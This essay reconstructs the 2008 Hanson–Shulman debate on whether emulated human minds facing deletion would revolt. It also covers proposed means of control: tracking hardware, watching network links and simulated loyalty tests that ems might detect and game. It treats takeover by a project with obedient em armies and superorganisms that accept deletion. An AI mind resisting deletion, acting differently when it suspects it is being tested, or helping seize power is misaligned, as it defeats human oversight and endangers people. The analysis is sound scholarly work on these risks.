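# Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson on Evicting Brain Emulations: The November 2008 Exchange

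## What future were Hanson and Shulman arguing about?

In November 2008 Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about a future economy in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Shulman posted "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" on 23 November, and Hanson replied the next day with "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". Shulman asked what millions of copies would do if they learned that the owners of their hardware were about to delete them. He expected them to seize the owners' wealth unless someone kept them under very firm control, and he thought control that firm would also let one group take over the world. Hanson thought ordinary precautions would prevent a revolt, and he saw no obvious path from those precautions to a world government.

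Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years in AI research. Shulman, who wrote as a guest, was later a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the affiliation he gave in his *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. *Overcoming Bias* was then a group blog, and most of its posts came from Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to the wiki entry *Overcoming Bias* by Babcock, PeerInfinity and Nesov. Hanson and Yudkowsky were in the middle of a longer debate about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, published the whole debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Shulman's post is chapter 19 and Hanson's reply is chapter 21. The book also reprints some of the comments under the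 posts, including the bluntest exchanges between the two men.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave and work as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described how someone might make one. Researchers first learn how small parts of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change state in response to the signals they receive. They then take apart one brain and record every part, along with its state and connections. A computer runs the resulting model. If the model of each part is good enough, the whole model should respond to the world as the original person did.

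In this scenario, people can emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do by understanding the program's language without knowing its purpose. In 1994 he called an emulated brain an "upload". In 2008 he first used "bot", then suggested "em" in a comment, and Yudkowsky adopted it.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson guessed that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be so hard that computers would match the brain's raw power long before programmers could match its software. The rest of the scenario depends on this order, because without human-level AI, skilled human minds stay scarce and valuable, and most wealth still consists of people's ability to work. If loyal human-level AIs came first, Hanson wrote, having them would be like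 owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and there would be hardly any point in working.

He still held this view in June 2008, a few months before the exchange, when he wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain. He roughly estimated that the first em would cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy perhaps millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

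### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson worked through the economics using the example of a contract lawyer who is already an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will start with nothing. For simplicity, Hanson assumed that she is indifferent to having more of herself around, so she considers only whether the copy would find its life worth living. The copy has her training from the start and can earn a contract lawyer's wage. If that wage covers some minimum standard of living, she agrees. She may agree even if nobody gives the copy any money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

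Hanson made the argument in words, but it fits on one line. Let *w* be the wage a copy can earn, *p* the payments on its loan, and *m* the lowest income at which the lawyer thinks a copy's life worth having. She agrees to another copy as long as

*w* − *p* ≥ *m*.

Each copy adds a contract lawyer to the market and lowers *w* slightly. She stops making copies when *w* falls to *m* + *p*. An em with a lower *m* keeps making them, so the wage falls to roughly the lowest that any capable em will accept.

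Many ems might refuse to reason like this, but wages would still fall, because a few willing ems could supply the whole market. Hanson added the condition that there must be enough willing ems that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. In the end there are more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one em. The mind that is copied is called a template, and all the ems descended from one original person form a copy clan. The same thing happens a little later in trades that no em has yet learned, because an em can also borrow to pay for its training.

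Human populations have never grown at this speed. A child needs years of care and schooling before it can earn, while a copy can start work at once. Hanson concluded that the em population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and lenders could finance it.

Hanson thought wages could stop falling at one of two points. The first depends on ems' values, and is reached when almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The second is subsistence, where a still poorer life would make ems so much less productive that they could not afford even that life. A subsistence wage here is one that just covers the cost of the hardware an em runs on. Hanson admitted that few productive people today would work for so little, so wages would stop at the first point if values stayed fixed.

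He expected them to change. Ems who accept low pay make more copies, and their copies inherit their outlook far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Lenders speed this up by seeking out capable people with "extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay. The argument depends mainly on this step, which requires only that a few of the people scanned be unusual in this way and that nobody have the power to stop them from copying themselves.

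In this debate, a capital holder is anyone, human or em, who owns hardware, training investments or other wealth that earns a return. Hanson expected total wealth to rise steeply even as wages collapsed, so a human who could no longer earn a living might still grow richer by holding shares, including shares in firms that lend to ems. For this to happen, he argued, ems must compete hard enough that a large part of their wages goes to repayment, and the law must let lenders protect themselves, for instance by refusing credit to any em whose clan includes a deliberate defaulter. Humans' comfort would therefore depend on a vast, poor em population continuing to pay its debts, and Shulman challenged this point in 2008.

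The bioethicist James Hughes had earlier criticized the scenario on different grounds, calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson debated it by email in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hanson replied that he had mainly made a forecast, and that economists start from a model with little regulation because it is the simplest. He also corrected a common misreading by explaining that ems would win jobs by costing less and need not be more capable than people. As an illustration, he suggested that an unregulated em might earn a dollar a year.

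Hughes wanted labour laws and, if necessary, limits on copying. Hanson answered that any rule that raised em wages far above the cost of making an em would work by keeping most ems from existing, and Hughes agreed. Both expected unrestrained copying to drive wages down, but they disagreed about whether governments could and should restrain it. Hanson thought evasion would increase as the law pushed wages higher.

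### Free, enslaved or illegal

Low wages leave open what rights an em would have. Hanson took this up in IEEE Spectrum and quoted the passage again on the blog when commenters raised slavery. A government could ban ems, or allow only those "born" with enough wealth for a life of leisure. He thought that nothing short of draconian worldwide enforcement would make such laws hold, because the profits from cheap workers would feed a large black market. Poor ems would exist in huge numbers, and local politics would settle their status. They might be

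- illegal, like undocumented migrants;
- slaves of their creators or owners;
- free minds who rent their bodies, and face "eviction" if they do not pay;
- free minds in debt for their bodies, and face "repossession" if they do not pay.

Hanson said that his economic conclusions hardly depended on which of these was most common. In a comment, he said he preferred "free ems who rent or borrow bodies", and he had already warned in the 1994 essay that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise. Shulman therefore based his argument on free renters and borrowers.

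Whether an em is free or a slave makes less difference to it than it may seem. Eviction here means removing an em from its hardware because it can no longer pay the rent or the loan. This ends the em's life unless someone runs it elsewhere. A slave whose work no longer covers the cost of running it faces much the same prospect. A free em can save and become a capital holder itself, but a wage near subsistence leaves little to save.

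### The quarrel of 22 November

Shulman wrote his post in response to an argument that had begun the day before. In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described how the first ems might reach the market. Dozens of groups would try once a project with a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. One would succeed, but he doubted it could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. Technical knowledge would leak, as it had in farming and industry, and the leader would do better by selling ems than by hoarding them. Some people would become fabulously rich, but he could not see one project taking over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. He expected self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful, as it always had.

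Shulman objected in the comments that copying is itself a way to build a cartel. The first project could choose templates who shared an ideology and then run millions of workers with the same aims. He also doubted that self-interest would protect a weak group from a strong one. The strong group usually has reason to spare the weak one because it can trade with it or tax it, but that reason disappears once the weak group costs more to support than its labour is worth. Hanson replied that firms seeking profit would select for sanity and earning power, that even twins fight, and that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Yudkowsky sided with Shulman, finding it historically unrealistic that ems who were smarter, faster and far more numerous than biological humans would passively let those humans trade them. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really could not imagine great inequality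 without the poor exterminating the rich, and Shulman cited historical massacres of prosperous minorities in response.

Shulman did not rule out peace. He wanted treaties backed by inspection, since the alternative was to trust the motives of whoever led the race. Hanson saw no such race. He considered emulation another technology that would be cheaper than its competitors, and he expected firms and nations to adopt it because it was profitable.

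By this point the two were largely discussing different futures, Shulman one shaped by governments and first movers, and Hanson one shaped by a crowded market. Shulman followed up with two posts. In the first, published the same day, he argued that a single emulation project could pull ahead very fast. In the second, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", he accepted Hanson's market for the sake of argument, with many producers, many templates and wages near subsistence, and asked whether capital holders could keep what they owned.

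### Where the premise stands in 2026

Nobody has yet made an em, or even a validated emulation of a much smaller brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, but they also described large gains since 2008. Laboratories have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

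Recording of neural activity lags behind. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and researchers cannot yet work out a neuron's behaviour from its wiring alone. Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that good models of the brain's parts might take longer than scanners and computers, and he has been right so far.

The news from 2026 is consistent with this. In September, Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia published a wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone*, from Google Research, describes it as the largest brain map to date. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of the "fly" playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded, "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration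 had said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others. In March, The Decoder reported that the start-up Eon Systems had connected a fly brain model to a simulated body and hoped to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years.

Stanford University's project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain is less like Hanson's idea than it sounds. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the plan is to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Functional MRI, one of the project's main methods, cannot resolve single neurons, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues give it little space in their report. A model that pools data from a hundred people also would not be a copy of any one of them, whereas Hanson's lawyer is worth copying because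 the copy keeps her training.

Meanwhile, AI systems that nobody copied from a brain have come first. Companies train them on text and other data, and they already do a great deal of the work that Hanson expected early ems to do, such as writing and mathematics. If an AI system does a contract lawyer's job for less than the cost of an em's hardware, the wage falls below subsistence before the first copy exists, and no lender will finance it. The scenario now works only if ems keep an advantage in some kinds of work or governments hold other AI back. Hanson had acknowledged this limit. He told his commenters in 2008 that he was assuming emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence", and in 1994 he had written that the era of uploads would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost.

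## Why did Shulman expect emulations to seize capital rather than accept eviction?

Shulman started from a comment on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) in which Yudkowsky had sided with him. Yudkowsky doubted that ems would put up with humans "sitting on top of" them for more than a week of human time, which would be about nineteen years for an em running at a thousand times human speed. Shulman thought the ems' position was even worse than Yudkowsky's comment suggested. Most would be poor and could expect to die before long, legally, because they could no longer pay their debts.

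### The Alices and the Bobs

In Shulman's example, millions of em programmers live in one of Google's server farms. All are copies of a single template named Alice and specialize in the same programming language. Then a new language replaces it, and demand for the Alices' work drops. Another group of ems, the Bobs, know the new language and offer the same service for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which Shulman called "the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions". He asked whether they would go peacefully or would use politics, violence and any other available means to get capital from its owners.

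The Alices cannot all learn the new language, because teaching them separately would be very wasteful. If a course takes 1,000 hours, putting a million Alices through it would use a billion hours of running time, while teaching one em and copying her a million times would use 1,000 hours plus whatever computing the copying requires. An em on a subsistence wage cannot spare 1,000 hours anyway. An investor therefore pays for one em to study, probably at very high speed, and recovers the loan from the wages of her copies. These copies can pay more for hardware than untrained ems, who lose their place on it. Even if the student were an Alice and her clan survived, the million Alices who never took the course would still face eviction.

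Shulman expected this to happen repeatedly. Better templates would come at first from scanning more people, and later from better training. Because retraining one em costs so little, even a modest change in the market would justify a new course, and each new course would displace another population. A human programmer with an outdated skill can take a worse job or study for a few months, but an em whose whole wage goes on rent can do neither, so a rival who is a few per cent more productive is enough to end her life.

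### The argument in steps

Shulman summarized his case in four points, but some of his reasoning appears only in the surrounding text. The full argument follows.

1. Investors back the ems that bring the highest return, so the most productive templates soon make up most of the population.
2. Most of the gains go to whoever paid for the scanning, training and hardware. These investors can choose among many ems, so the ems stay near subsistence unless they own capital themselves.
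3. A slightly better template can displace a whole population of older copies. Most ems therefore expect that they will soon be unable to pay their rent, and that deletion will follow.
4. Ems who face deletion will use politics or force to stay alive if they think it might work.
5. Success in politics or war depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal title. Ems have the numbers and the ability, and an em army would have the weapons.
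6. Capital holders will therefore probably lose their property, unless someone can reliably make ems obey even when obedience means their own deletion.

The conflict threatens ems with deletion and capital holders with expropriation. Shulman's conclusion is conditional, because he allowed that coercion or control over ems' motives might secure their obedience. But he argued against Hanson that such control would also make a singleton feasible.

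Hanson himself had argued that wages would be low, and low wages would lead to rapid displacement once trained minds can be copied. It is doubtful whether ems who want to live would manage to act together, and whether they would need to take very much.

### What it would cost to save the Alices

Suppose a million Alices each earn 10 a day and pay 10 in rent. The Bobs earn 10.50 on the same hardware and bid the rent up to 10.50, which leaves each Alice 0.50 short. Covering the shortfall for every Alice would cost 500,000 a day, just under 5 per cent of the 10.5 million that the hardware now brings in. An owner who left the rent at 10 would earn as much as before.

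Redistribution therefore costs owners very little at first, compared with what the Alices stand to lose. An Alice has reason to take enormous risks over 0.50 a day, but an owner would be foolish to risk the whole server farm for it. A rent freeze or a small tax looks more likely than a war. Either would take some of the return on capital by political means, but most owners would hardly notice.

Later waves cause the trouble. If each one raises the market rent by another 0.50 and the Alices still earn 10, the subsidy takes *n*/(20 + *n*) of the market rent after *n* waves.

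| Waves | Market rent per day | Each Alice's shortfall | Daily cost for a million Alices | Share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.50 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 12.50 | 2.50 | 2.5 million | 20% |
| 10 | 15.00 | 5.00 | 5 million | 33% |
| 20 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 10 million | 50% |

If nobody wants the old programming language, the Alices earn nothing and the subsidy has to cover their entire rent. With growth, the subsidy's share would be smaller. If owners add a million machines for each new group of ems and keep every earlier group running, it is a quarter after twenty waves instead of a half. Still, an owner who looks ahead has a reason to refuse even the first small payment. The Alices can see that, so they have a reason to demand the hardware itself instead of a promise of cheap rent.

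On a fixed stock of hardware, saving each Alice also keeps a Bob from living. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson had already said that he could not tell who the "deserving poor" would be in such a world. He thought the poorest in money terms were the uploads that a policy might prevent from existing. A heavily copied clan might be rich as a whole even though each member was poor.

Biological humans have more to fear from redistribution than em owners do. Shulman pointed out in the comments that even without violence, egalitarian redistribution would push humans below subsistence. An equal share of the economy could support an em comfortably but be too small to feed a human. He thought free uploading would not help much either, because almost nobody would have the skills to compete with the ems already at work.

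### From grievance to revolt

Every Alice would benefit from a successful revolt whether or not she took part, and those who moved first would run the greatest risk. Poor people have often stayed quiet for this reason. The Alices are better placed than most to act together, since they share a past, can guess how the others think and face eviction at about the same time. Punishment would also do little to deter someone about to be deleted. In his later paper on superorganisms, Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related ems whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such ems would have little trouble starting a revolt if the group they served was their own clan.

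Even so, the Alices would be a small part of the em population and would need allies. Shulman suggested the many other ems who expected the same fate. These ems would gain from a rule against eviction, but the Bobs would lose from it immediately, because they need the Alices' hardware to exist in large numbers. Supporting the Alices would protect a Bob when his own skills go out of date, which may be worth the immediate loss if the next wave is a few months away, but not if he can expect decades of work first. Faster displacement would therefore give the Alices more allies. Ems who have saved enough to own hardware would have reason to side with the owners.

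Shulman noted that democracies would have to either deny ems the vote or hand them political power. An em majority with the vote could raise taxes on capital without anyone risking her life, and would avoid most of the difficulty of organizing a revolt. His argument is strongest in the world Hanson said he preferred, where ems are free, if that freedom includes the vote. It depends much more on force if ems are slaves or cannot vote.

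### Do poor majorities attack rich minorities?

Hanson had asked what social science supported the idea that the poor would exterminate the rich. Shulman replied that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved expropriating and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. He linked to *World on Fire* (2003), a book by the law professor Amy Chua.

Chua wrote about "market-dominant minorities", such as the Chinese in Indonesia, who made up about 3 per cent of the population and by her estimate controlled around 70 per cent of the private economy. Free markets make such a group richer, and democracy gives power to a majority that resents the group. Under President Suharto the Indonesian state had suppressed that resentment, and as the country became more democratic in 1998, anti-Chinese violence broke out in all its major cities.

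Some of the worst genocides fit Shulman's description. An essay from the Hoover Institution places the killing of the Armenians and the Holocaust in a long history of violence against "middleman minorities", groups that live by trade and lending. But the claim that most genocides fit is much harder to defend. In *Democracy, Markets and Doomsaying*, his review of Chua's book, Ginsburg recalls the mass murders of the 1970s by the Pakistani army in Bangladesh, the Indonesian army in East Timor, Idi Amin in Uganda and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The Bengalis were the poorer part of Pakistan and a majority of its people, and the East Timorese were not a rich minority either.

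Violence on that scale is also uncommon, even during severe political upheaval. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, found that genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of the 126 internal wars and regime collapses that started between 1955 and 1997.

Chua's theory has not held up well as a general rule. Ginsburg objected that she relied on anecdotes and defined democracy so loosely that Rwanda before the genocide could count as one. Thailand also has a prosperous Chinese minority, and it introduced democratic and economic reforms together after 1997 without a backlash against that minority. Malaysia, which had suffered serious ethnic violence a generation earlier, gave the majority preferential treatment while keeping its economy fairly open, and the violence declined. Malaysia's approach looks like the cheap settlement the Alices' landlords could offer after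 the first wave.

Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin (2007), in *World on Fire?*, tested the theory on 107 countries from 1984 to 2003 by asking whether ethnic violence rose with democracy and globalization in countries that had a rich minority. They found no such effect worldwide, but strong evidence of one in sub-Saharan Africa. The journal version, *Democracy, globalization and ethnic violence* (2013), came to the same conclusion. The test bears only partly on Shulman's claim. It compared each country with itself over time, so it could not show whether countries with a rich minority are more violent in general. The two economists also had no direct count of ethnic violence, so they multiplied a rating of ethnic tension by a rating of internal conflict.

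The Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020) helps explain why Hanson and Shulman could both believe that history supported them. Decades of research found no clear link between conflict and inequality among individuals, but national inequality between ethnic groups does make civil war more likely. Hanson was talking about rich and poor people in general, while Shulman was talking about groups, and the line between humans and ems, or between Alices and Bobs, would be sharper than most ethnic divisions.

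The pogroms in the Russian Empire are a closer parallel to the Alices' situation than anything in Chua. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020) mapped attacks on Jews between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the part of the empire where Jews were allowed to live. They divided the region into small squares and compared the timing of pogroms with crop failures, grain prices and political crises. In an average year, the chance of a pogrom in any one square was 0.5 per cent. When a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided with political turmoil, the estimated chance rose to 12.5 per cent in places where Jews did all the moneylending and grain trading, but was about zero where they had the smallest share of that business.

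Grosfeld and colleagues explain the violence through debt. In quiet times, lenders let peasants postpone payment after a bad harvest, because both sides expected to do business again. During a revolution or a lost war, nobody could trust promises about next year, so lenders wanted their money at once, and violence followed. An obsolete Alice will never earn enough to repay, so her landlord gains nothing by waiting, even in good times. Postponing payment, which usually kept the peace between peasants and their creditors, would therefore never work for her, and this supports Shulman better than the examples he chose.

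The same study gives Hanson some support. The empire's largest famine, in 1891, came during a period of political stability and set off no pogroms. Hunger and debt were not enough to cause them while people expected the political order to last. Grosfeld and colleagues also cite research on minorities whose neighbours spared them because they were useful, such as Muslim traders in South Asian ports. Capital holders would be useful to ems as long as they paid for new hardware and training. But the Alices would not benefit from the next round of training, which would only bring them more competition.

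Ginsburg notes that rich minorities that suffer attacks are usually also politically weak. Capital holders would have political power when the first ems arrived, since they or their allies would run the governments and command the armies. Shulman's prediction therefore becomes more plausible later, once ems do most of the governing and soldiering as well as most other work.

### Would people keep their property if machines did the work?

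People now have the same argument about AI systems that are not copied from brains. Those who expect humans to stay comfortable point out that capitalism and property rights have lasted a long time. The best case for their view is that secure property benefits every owner. If AI systems or the firms running them also hold property, taking it from humans would set a precedent that threatens them all. Humans might also own a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy, so letting them keep it would cost other owners little. Retired people already live on their savings without working, and governments mostly let them.

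Pessimists answer with the English enclosures, in which landowners fenced off common land that villagers had long used. The economy carried on well enough, but many of the villagers became landless labourers. Optimists reply that enclosure made farming more productive and that later generations ate better because of it. They are probably right, but the question here is whether the existing owners would keep what they had. Enclosure shows that a country can protect property in general while its lawmakers take away a particular group's rights. Retired people have votes, and they have children who expect to grow old themselves. Humans with nothing to offer a machine economy might still have votes, but they would need the machines to keep respecting the result.

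An em wants to live because the person it was copied from did, so Shulman could take the Alices' motive for granted. But an AI system that wasn't copied from a brain may not mind being deleted. Its human owners could still lose their property to other people who controlled more powerful machines, as the villagers lost theirs to their neighbours.

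## Can evictions be enforced without revolt or a single world power?

Hanson thought Shulman had misjudged how poor people regard death. In his reply of 24 November, he wrote that ordinary people in poor cultures had accepted genocide, mass slavery, the killing of slaves and old people who could no longer work, and the starvation of the poor. The vast majority of these cultures were not totalitarian. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," he wrote, and he attributed modern objections to wealth. He also expected the new way of life to spread whether or not anyone approved. Farming repelled hunters and industry repelled farmers, but the few groups that adopted each one did so well that they converted or displaced the rest.

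A culture can accept slavery even when its slaves do not. Most of Hanson's examples show what rulers and neighbours would tolerate, but Shulman had asked about the people who were going to die. Genocide is the weakest example, because killers have often deceived or disarmed their victims first. In 1942 the Germans told the Jews they deported from Warsaw that they were going east to work. The armed uprising came in April 1943, when those who remained knew what deportation meant. Unlike the earlier deportees, the Alices, Shulman's obsolete programmers, know from the start that eviction means death.

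The killing of the old is a closer comparison, because old people in such cultures had grown up with the custom and their deaths left more food for their families. An Alice is in a similar position if a better-trained Alice replaces her, but not if a Bob does. Famine victims seldom rebel, partly because hunger weakens them, whereas an em can work at full strength until someone switches her off.

Slaves did revolt, and their success depended heavily on numbers and on who had the weapons. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, nearly half a million slaves lived among about 60,000 free people. They revolted in 1791, and by 1804 they had ended slavery and founded a state. In the American South, slaves were about a third of the population and armed patrols watched the roads. Revolts there were few and small, and the militia put down Nat Turner's 1831 revolt in Virginia within about two days. Jamaica had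 a large slave majority and repeated revolts, but British troops put down even the biggest, in 1831–32. Hanson can point to long periods of obedience under terrible conditions. But slave owners could usually call on soldiers who were not slaves, while in a mature em economy the soldiers would be ems too.

### Paying ems to retire

Hanson also expected lenders to plan for ems becoming obsolete. Where ems were free, owners might have to promise them a good enough retirement before the ems would agree to a loan, "perhaps immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality". The slow speed makes this affordable. In *The Age of Em*, his book about the scenario, Hanson (2016) estimated that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed.

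If an Alice pays 10 a day in rent at full speed, she pays 0.01 at a thousandth of that speed. If savings earn 0.1 per cent interest a day, an endowment of 10, equal to one day's full-speed rent, covers her slower rent forever. But her memories take up the same space however slowly she thinks, so she also has a fixed storage cost. If storage costs 0.05 a day, she needs an endowment of 60, of which 50 goes on storage, and slowing her down further saves very little. Even so, a million retired Alices would cost 60,000 a day, against 10 million to keep them all at full speed with no work.

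In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that ems would typically work at 1,000 times human speed and that the em era might last only a year or two. An em who retired by slowing to human speed might therefore experience only a year or two of retirement before whatever came next.

Competition would also gradually eliminate the guarantee. Hanson expected em cultures that rarely suffered revolts even without it to have a substantial advantage. Leaving storage aside, an endowment of 10 adds 1 per cent to the rent of an em who works for 100 days, and 10 per cent to the rent of one who works for ten. The guarantee would therefore cost the most where ems became obsolete fastest, which is also where owners would have the most reason to fear a revolt.

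### Six precautions

For societies without slavery, Hanson listed six ways to avoid revolts. One was for lenders to fit em bodies with something like LoJack, a device for tracing stolen cars, which would find and disable any body due for repossession. This would stop an em like Alice from running off with her hardware, but she could still send a copy of herself elsewhere, so owners would also have to watch every connection out of the building. Whoever disables the bodies may also be an em who expects to be evicted next.

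Owners could introduce new versions slowly, so that potential rebels would not all face eviction at once. But delay would cost money for any owner who had just paid to train the Bobs, and each owner would prefer that the others wait. Without a cartel or a regulator, the slow rollout might not last.

Hanson also suggested keeping apart copies that will go out of date together. Distance makes it harder for fast minds to meet. According to *The Age of Em*, ems at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. But separated ems could still send messages, and copies of one person can guess each other's plans without any. The precaution is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's later forecast that ems in mass labour markets would start work together, socialize mainly with their own team and end together.

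If owners train a clan in several skills, the clan survives when one skill loses its value. Some Alices die, but the others have a reason to keep the peace. How well this works depends on how much each Alice cares about her clan. If she mainly wants to survive herself, she gains nothing from a sister who knows the new language.

Employers could refuse to train ems with any history of revolt, even in simulated tests. These tests would tell employers far more than a job interview, because they could put the same mind through thousands of temptations. Hanson later added that ems would agree to enter simulations they could not tell from reality, so an em who saw a chance to rebel would suspect a test and behave. The risk is that all the copies share a flaw, because if a template would rebel only in circumstances that no tester thought of, a million copies may meet those circumstances on the same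 day.

Finally, the owners who shut an em down could be other copies of the same em. An Alice might accept the decision more readily from someone who shares her past, or the owner might pity her and refuse to do it. Hanson had told Shulman two days earlier that even twins fight, which is a reason to doubt that family feeling would decide the outcome.

He did not know which method would work best but was willing to "bet something will". One of them probably would work against a revolt by a single clan. General discontent is harder to contain, because nearly all these precautions depend on guards and network operators acting against ems in their own position. Owners could pay these few workers in capital and generous pensions, as rulers have long paid their bodyguards.

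### From obedient ems to world control

Shulman agreed that such methods could work and said he had already considered several of them. But he objected that anyone who could make whole clans submit to deletion could also use obedient ems to create a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. He wrote that competition between tribes and states had prevented anyone in the past from holding back more efficient ways of life worldwide. In his view, there were now fewer independent powers, and whoever led in emulation would be tempted to use that advantage to stop the competition.

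This requires a project well ahead of its rivals. Shulman had explained why he expected one in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", on 22 November. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years already spent on improving emulation, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

More knowledge raises *e*, which lets the same machines run more researchers. Before its first cheap em, the project relies on a few thousand human staff. Afterwards, a government could give it a large part of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies.

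Shulman did not say how *e* depends on *s*, and the size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on that relationship. Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and then runs 5 million emulated researchers at human speed. If *e* rises with the square root of *s*, efficiency doubles in about a day and a half and reaches about 126 times its starting level after six months. If *e* rises only with the logarithm of *s*, efficiency increases by about 65 per cent in six months. Both figures are generous because they assume that the researchers never duplicate each other's work. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of easy gains followed by a sharp slowdown, which would still put the leader far ahead for as long as it kept its methods secret.

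In the comments, Hanson called the model a basic economic confusion. He argued that rivals with money can invest in research too, and that the project gives up the rent it could have earned on every em it uses for its own research. Shulman answered that at first only the leader would know how to run an em cheaply, so its spending would buy far more research than anyone else's. Shulman was right for as long as the leader could keep that knowledge secret, but he and Hanson disagreed about how long that would be.

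Under Hanson's reply of 24 November, Shulman asked him to estimate the chance that a secret government project, run in Stalin's manner and with a six-month lead, could use these methods of control to establish a singleton. Shulman saw no reason to put the chance below 1 per cent. Hanson gave no figure. He said that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice was remotely enough to produce a totalitarian world regime. If Shulman had a detailed model of how one would arise, Hanson said, he needed to convince people of it. Shulman replied that he had a model covering the politics of em societies, the methods of control and the logistics of a takeover, but that it would take several posts to explain. The exchange ended without Shulman presenting it.

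Hanson was right about repossession, because an owner who wants to switch off a debtor only needs to make sure she can't prevent it, whereas an army has to take risks and use its judgement for its commander. Shulman's inference works better for the guards, if they must act against ems like themselves while expecting the same fate. Anyone who can produce millions of such guards can also produce soldiers. But if owners buy their guards' loyalty, they have no technique for making everyone else loyal.

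Five days later, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson returned to his objection that there need be no race. He argued that every big technology helps some groups more than others, so people can treat any of them as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. He asked what made ems different and warned that careless talk could start such a war. But he conceded that if one group made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers were already cheap, it could become enormously rich, and that if it thought it was in a total war, it might use that wealth to gain overwhelming military power.

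Yudkowsky replied that beliefs about war decide the outcome only when one group would pull ahead unless everyone shared their discoveries. He argued that if progress is smoother, nobody wins everything even without sharing, and if it comes in sudden jumps, somebody gets the chance to take over regardless of what people believed beforehand.

*The Age of Em* links the size of the lead to the order in which the technologies arrive. If computers are the last to become good enough, people see ems coming and many groups can make them. If cell models come last, the transition is narrow and takes people by surprise. Cell models still lag well behind in 2026, so Shulman's secret leader is more plausible than Hanson's crowded market would suggest.

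### Ems who accept deletion

The Alices of 2008 wanted to live, but in his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman explained why competition would favour ems who did not mind dying. An employer could save an em's state when she was most alert, copy that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would have time to get tired or bored, and Shulman thought output might rise severalfold. Employers could also try out different courses on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best students and delete the rest. Ems who feared deletion would try to escape such arrangements. Others might accept deletion because they saw another copy's survival as their own, or because they cared more about some cause. The ems who accepted it would produce more, which would let them displace everyone else.

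Evictions would then need little force, though creditors would be safe only if the group's aims included paying them. The danger of a singleton would grow. A superorganism could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies of a few saved minds, and replace each copy before its loyalties changed. There might be as many of these officers as other residents. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own people in retaliation. That loss would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but a superorganism, which deletes and replaces its members every day, would recover once it had built new hardware.

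Rival superorganisms could also make treaties and send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory. They would allow the inspectors only short public messages and regularly return them to an earlier saved state, to keep them from carrying off military secrets. Each side would trust the inspectors because some were copies of its own members. Shulman thought ems would have good reason to attempt this, because competition might otherwise force them to adopt changes to their minds that raised output at the risk of insanity or altered values.

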